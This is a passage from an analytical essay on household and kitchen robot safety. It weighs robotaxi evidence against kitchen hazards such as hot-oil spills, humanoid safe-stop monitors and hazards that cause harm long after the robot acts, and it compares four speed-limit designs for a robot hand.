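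In testing, a car company can count every touch as a failure, but a robot maker has to separate wanted touches from harmful ones, and camera images may not show the difference. Tsai and colleagues note that a dangerously hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one. Driving data does not help with this, and a better vision network may not either, so the robot needs a thermal sensor.

Household robots also remain in development because they still struggle with unfamiliar objects. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their flagship humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Hurst said "Not reliably," and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved either. Makers will therefore keep changing the hardware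 and software, and each change weakens the evidence they collected before it.

Findings often fail to carry over even from one robot to another. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes vulnerabilities that researchers found on one kind of machine and could not transfer to another, and safeguards that fit only a particular robot, task or setting. It counts automated vehicles among these machines. It proposes shared remedies, such as a common way to represent unsafe states, which would help methods transfer between machines, but a car's rate of missed detections still wouldn't apply to a robot in a kitchen.

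People could fill the gaps in reporting and in the human baseline. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, consider existing policies for industrial robots and automated vehicles insufficient for AI that acts in the physical world, and a reporting duty like NHTSA's would be an obvious addition. A baseline is harder to establish. A statistician could divide hospital-treated kitchen injuries by the hours people spend cooking, but people cause many of those injuries to themselves, while a robot mainly endangers the people around it. Privacy concerns make both harder. Sinha and his coauthors cite a Roomba vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020, and a family that knows the story may refuse the cameras that would show whom the robot had failed to detect.

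The remote staff who steer home robots may be temporary. Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*, describes 1X's use of them for NEO as an interim strategy until the company has enough training data. Robots that only ask questions, as robotaxis do, would still need many people, because many homes need chores done at the same times. If 5,000 robots cleared dinner in the same hour and each asked one question that took two minutes to answer, the maker would need about 170 people on duty.

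Regulators and makers can work on most of the differences in the table, but two look permanent. A useful home robot will always touch people, and extra speed will always be worth less in a home robot than in a car.

### When stopping is not safe

A stopped car may be in the way, but it stays upright and its brakes hold it. A kitchen robot may be carrying something that keeps moving after its hand stops.

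Suppose the robot holds a pan 24 centimeters across, filled with hot oil to 2 centimeters below the rim. If the hand brakes at 2 meters per second squared, the oil rises about 2.4 centimeters at the front edge, or more in a sudden stop because it sloshes, and spills toward the person the robot stopped for. Braking half as hard halves the rise but lengthens the stop. By the formula used earlier for walking people, the separation then grows from 1.83 to 2.88 meters at the higher speed, which would take up most of the kitchen, but only from 0.77 to 0.99 meters at 0.25 meters per second. Gentle braking is therefore practical only when the hand moves slowly.

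Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a real Franka arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller ignored the liquid. The water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was 5.3 degrees. A walking person covers another 22 centimeters in the extra 0.14 seconds, so a robot that fails to detect that its pan is full will also underestimate the distance it needs.

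A humanoid can topple if it loses power, so cutting the power may not be a safe way to stop it. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the power cut with a controlled stop, in which a separate program brings the robot to a standing pose with both feet planted. They apply the car industry's idea of a minimal risk condition to this pose and ask from which moments of a task the robot can reach it without falling or hitting anything.

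Researchers had a Unitree G1 humanoid do one job, which was to pick an object off a conveyor cart, carry it across the room and put it down. A simulator then restarted the robot from moments recorded along the way, triggered the stop at each one and labeled the moment safe or unsafe by the result. A neural network learned to predict the label from the robot's current state, so that it could order a stop while one would still work. Since most moments are easy to classify, the researchers sampled more densely where the network had been making mistakes. In simulation, this took about 40 percent less data than uniform sampling to reach almost the same accuracy.

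On five new runs with the real robot, the network recognized 94.1 percent of the unsafe moments and 70.0 percent of the safe ones. It therefore passed about one unsafe moment in 17 as safe, and would have interrupted the robot needlessly in 30 percent of the safe ones. The simulator also supplied the right answers for these runs, so the figures measure agreement with simulated stops and not with physical ones. In simulation, the researchers could trade one kind of error for the other:

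| Setting | Unsafe moments recognized | Safe moments recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Middle | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Most permissive | 81.5% | 98.9% |

When the floor had more grip than the training had covered, the share of unsafe moments recognized fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent, because the robot's feet stuck and its momentum tipped it over. In a kitchen, grip can change within a single step, between tiles, rubber mats and spilled oil.

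The unsafe moments clustered when the robot was picking things up and putting them down. Typically its legs were still and an arm hit something while moving to the stopping pose. In a kitchen, those are the moments when a person is most likely to be within reach. Sun and colleagues designed the pose for balance, with the arms raised beside the body, which would be unsafe if the robot were holding a pan of oil.

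They claim that recognizing more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies the risk reduction of SIL 2, a safety integrity level roughly comparable to performance level d. This claim is too generous. The 99 percent comes from simulation, at a setting that wrongly flags more than a third of safe moments as unsafe. The SIL 2 figure it matches is for protection needed about once a year or less, but a household robot would need this monitor many times a day. For protection in frequent use, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which the experiment didn't measure.

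Evidence from cars covers the related problem of what a machine does after it has stopped. Cruise's robotaxi did its worst damage by moving again, and Koopman wrote that Zoox came close to repeating that sequence in 2025, when one of its cars moved after a collision with an e-scooter rider. A robot maker can take the rule about staying put from those cases. But the question of whether the stop itself will spill, drop or topple something rarely comes up with cars.

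### How safety researchers use the precedent

Koopman extends the lessons of robotaxis to other machines. The abstract for his talk at Digital Futures' *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025) lists household robots among the systems it covers and uses robotaxi safety as its concrete example. In the Embedded interview, he asks listeners to generalize each car example to whatever they are building.

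He mostly carries over warnings from cars. Software without a single bug can still be dangerous if its requirements are wrong, as with rental scooters that braked hard at speed and threw their riders, possibly because nobody had written a rule against it. People also supervise badly when a machine is nearly always right. A driver whose car has stopped for a thousand red lights won't be ready when it runs one, and the owner of a kitchen robot won't be ready for its rare mistake. He also says that testing alone does not produce safety. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports this point from a talk in which he included humanoids.

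These lessons apply in a kitchen because they concern engineering and human attention, which don't depend on traffic. His standard also works there. He would judge a machine, case by case, against what a competent and careful person would have done. When robotaxis stopped in firehouse driveways, a careful driver could nearly always have rolled another few meters. A careful cook who knows there is a toddler in the house looks behind the island before swinging a hot pan around. But the standard applies to one incident at a time, usually afterward, so it can't supply the rate that an acceptance criterion needs.

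Koopman's arguments also give little support for relaxing limits. He points out that a scooter whose brakes physically cannot throw the rider needs no software to prevent it, and the same reasoning favors weak motors and a fixed speed in household robots. He says that 99 percent accuracy is excellent for a neural network, but that life-critical uses need six more nines. The illustrative kitchen calculation, which allowed one missed person in 5 million, required nearly five more.

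Tsai and colleagues at Berkeley begin with robots in unfamiliar homes. Their goal is "open-world safety", in which a robot keeps its protections in situations its developers did not foresee, including when it fails at its task. This requires protection to be both valid, meaning that the constraints in force fit the current scene and its history, and viable, meaning that the robot still has a safe way to obey them. Protection is not valid in the case of the lamp whose cord runs through the pitcher's handle, and it is not viable in the case of the full pan that the robot can no longer stop gently.

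Their paper adds most to the evidence from cars on how a robot should use an object's history. Suppose a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, gets interrupted while rinsing it, and is later asked to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, but the robot should keep restricting its use until it has checked the cloth directly, because a task record marked "cleaned" shows only that the robot tried to clean it. Cars face similar problems, as with the officer whom a Waymo car lost from view, but they need to remember such things for only seconds, while a kitchen robot may need to remember them for days.

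The paper reports no experiments, and its conclusions depend on the assumptions that faulty parts cannot bypass the safety mechanism and that the robot has enough information to act safely. In one of its examples, the robot's perception misses a person, and the safe outcome is to block the unsafe movement. Something other than that perception must detect the person to trigger the block. The paper recommends independent checks "where practical", a step that carmakers haven't measured either. Its advice to treat unresolved facts as unknown instead of safe is sound, and it implies that a limit should not rise when the cameras see nobody.

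Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, use a broader definition of hazard. Roboticists have mostly worked on collisions, forces and falls, where engineers can define unsafe positions and prove that a controller avoids them. A general-purpose robot can also hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leave a blanket on a space heater, or mix bleach with ammonia when asked to clean the kitchen. Nobody can list all such cases, and the harm may come long after the robot acts.

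A household robot's mistake can cause harm long after it is made, which undermines the kind of statistic that supports the case for Waymo. A crash has a time and place, so it is clear whether the car was there. If a blanket catches fire an hour after the robot has left the room, a count of injuries per hour of robot operation may never include the resulting injuries. Driverless cars have made comparable mistakes about what an object means for safety, most clearly with school buses, but the law already specified what drivers must do around a stopped bus. No comparable written rule covers a blanket in a kitchen.

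Sinha and colleagues also argue that evaluation should be continuous, as it is in driving, which applies easily to home robots. In their view, safety testing in the real world is unsafe by definition, so a safety case must rely mainly on simulators, question-and-answer benchmarks and small hardware trials. That would leave home robots without the evidence that has persuaded people about Waymo, a very large number of miles driven among the public. Hardware, which they say sets the ceiling for software safety, could partly make up for this. Soft limbs and touch sensors reduce the harm when perception fails, and a maker can test them in a laboratory.

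### Four designs for the kitchen robot

| Design | Evidence from cars that bears on it | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit: the hand never exceeds 0.25 m/s | Hardly any; no perception is involved in the limit | Force and spill tests with real loads and child-sized dummies |
| Perception may only tighten: 0.25 m/s or less | Tests and crash records of automatic emergency braking | Whether families come to rely on the slowing; whether sudden stops spill or topple |
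| Perception may relax the limit, up to a second fixed ceiling of 0.5 m/s | Track tests of missed pedestrians; effect of impact speed on injury | Proof that contact at 0.5 m/s is mild with every permitted load; a rough miss rate in homes |
| Perception alone sets the limit | Robotaxi crash rates, safety cases, recalls | A miss rate across many homes, a joint rate for backup checks, injury reports, a baseline |

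The fixed limit depends least on the evidence from cars, and the maker can support it with the failure-rate calculations that machine builders already use. The limit doesn't determine what the robot may pick up or whom it may hand things to. For those decisions, the school-bus and floodwater cases are a useful warning that a machine can detect an object correctly and still respond to it wrongly.

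The second design works like automatic emergency braking. In both, perception can lower the speed but not raise it, and if perception misses someone, the older protection is still in place, which is the driver in the car and the rated 0.25 in the robot. That makes the uneven results of the braking tests tolerable. A car that avoids the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs is better than the same car without the feature, and a kitchen robot that slows for most toddlers is better than one that slows for none, provided nobody comes to rely on it. Slowing is nearly always harmless, but stopping can cause harm, so the maker should let perception reduce the speed freely and test a full stop with a load in the hand as a separate maneuver.

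A speed limit of 0.5 meters per second looks like a good compromise. The 40-item job takes 9 minutes 20 seconds, which achieves two-thirds of the possible time saving, and the hand has a quarter of the energy it would have at full speed. This is because time is inversely proportional to speed, while energy rises with the square of speed. With the same reaction time and braking as before, the required separation is 1.09 meters instead of 1.83.

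This design makes sense only if contact at 0.5 causes injuries, such as bruises, that are acceptable now and then but not every day, and perception keeps them rare. If contact at that speed were harmless, the maker could fix the limit there and leave perception out. For injuries as mild as bruises, ISO 13849-1 would require level b or c instead of e. The camera check in the earlier illustration, wrong once in 2,000 hours, would still have about 50 times the highest error rate allowed at level b. But demonstrating that allowed rate, one error in 100,000 hours, takes 300,000 error-free hours, which a thousand robots could complete in 38 days. No robotaxi offers a direct precedent, because none is limited to a speed at which failing to detect a pedestrian would be safe. The closest precedent is the European rule that a stopped car may creep at no more than 6 km/h when a remote operator asks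 it to move.

The fourth design is the most similar in structure to a robotaxi, so its maker would most want to cite Waymo. Waymo's record comes from cars with lidar, radar, maps and remote staff, on streets with rules, and it shows that this combination can work after years of driving. A robot with only cameras is more like Tesla's robotaxis, whose record is short and comes from easy streets. The maker would need nearly every item in the table's last column before its first sale, but could collect most of them only by selling robots.

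The second design avoids that circularity. A robot held to 0.25 can still continuously compute whether its cameras would have allowed 1.0, and log the answer without acting on it. If a touch sensor or a rated presence sensor then registers a person where the cameras reported none, the maker has found a missed detection without exposing anyone to a hand moving at 1.0. Enough hours of this in enough homes would produce the miss rate that the third and fourth designs lack, though only for people who behave as they do around a slow robot.
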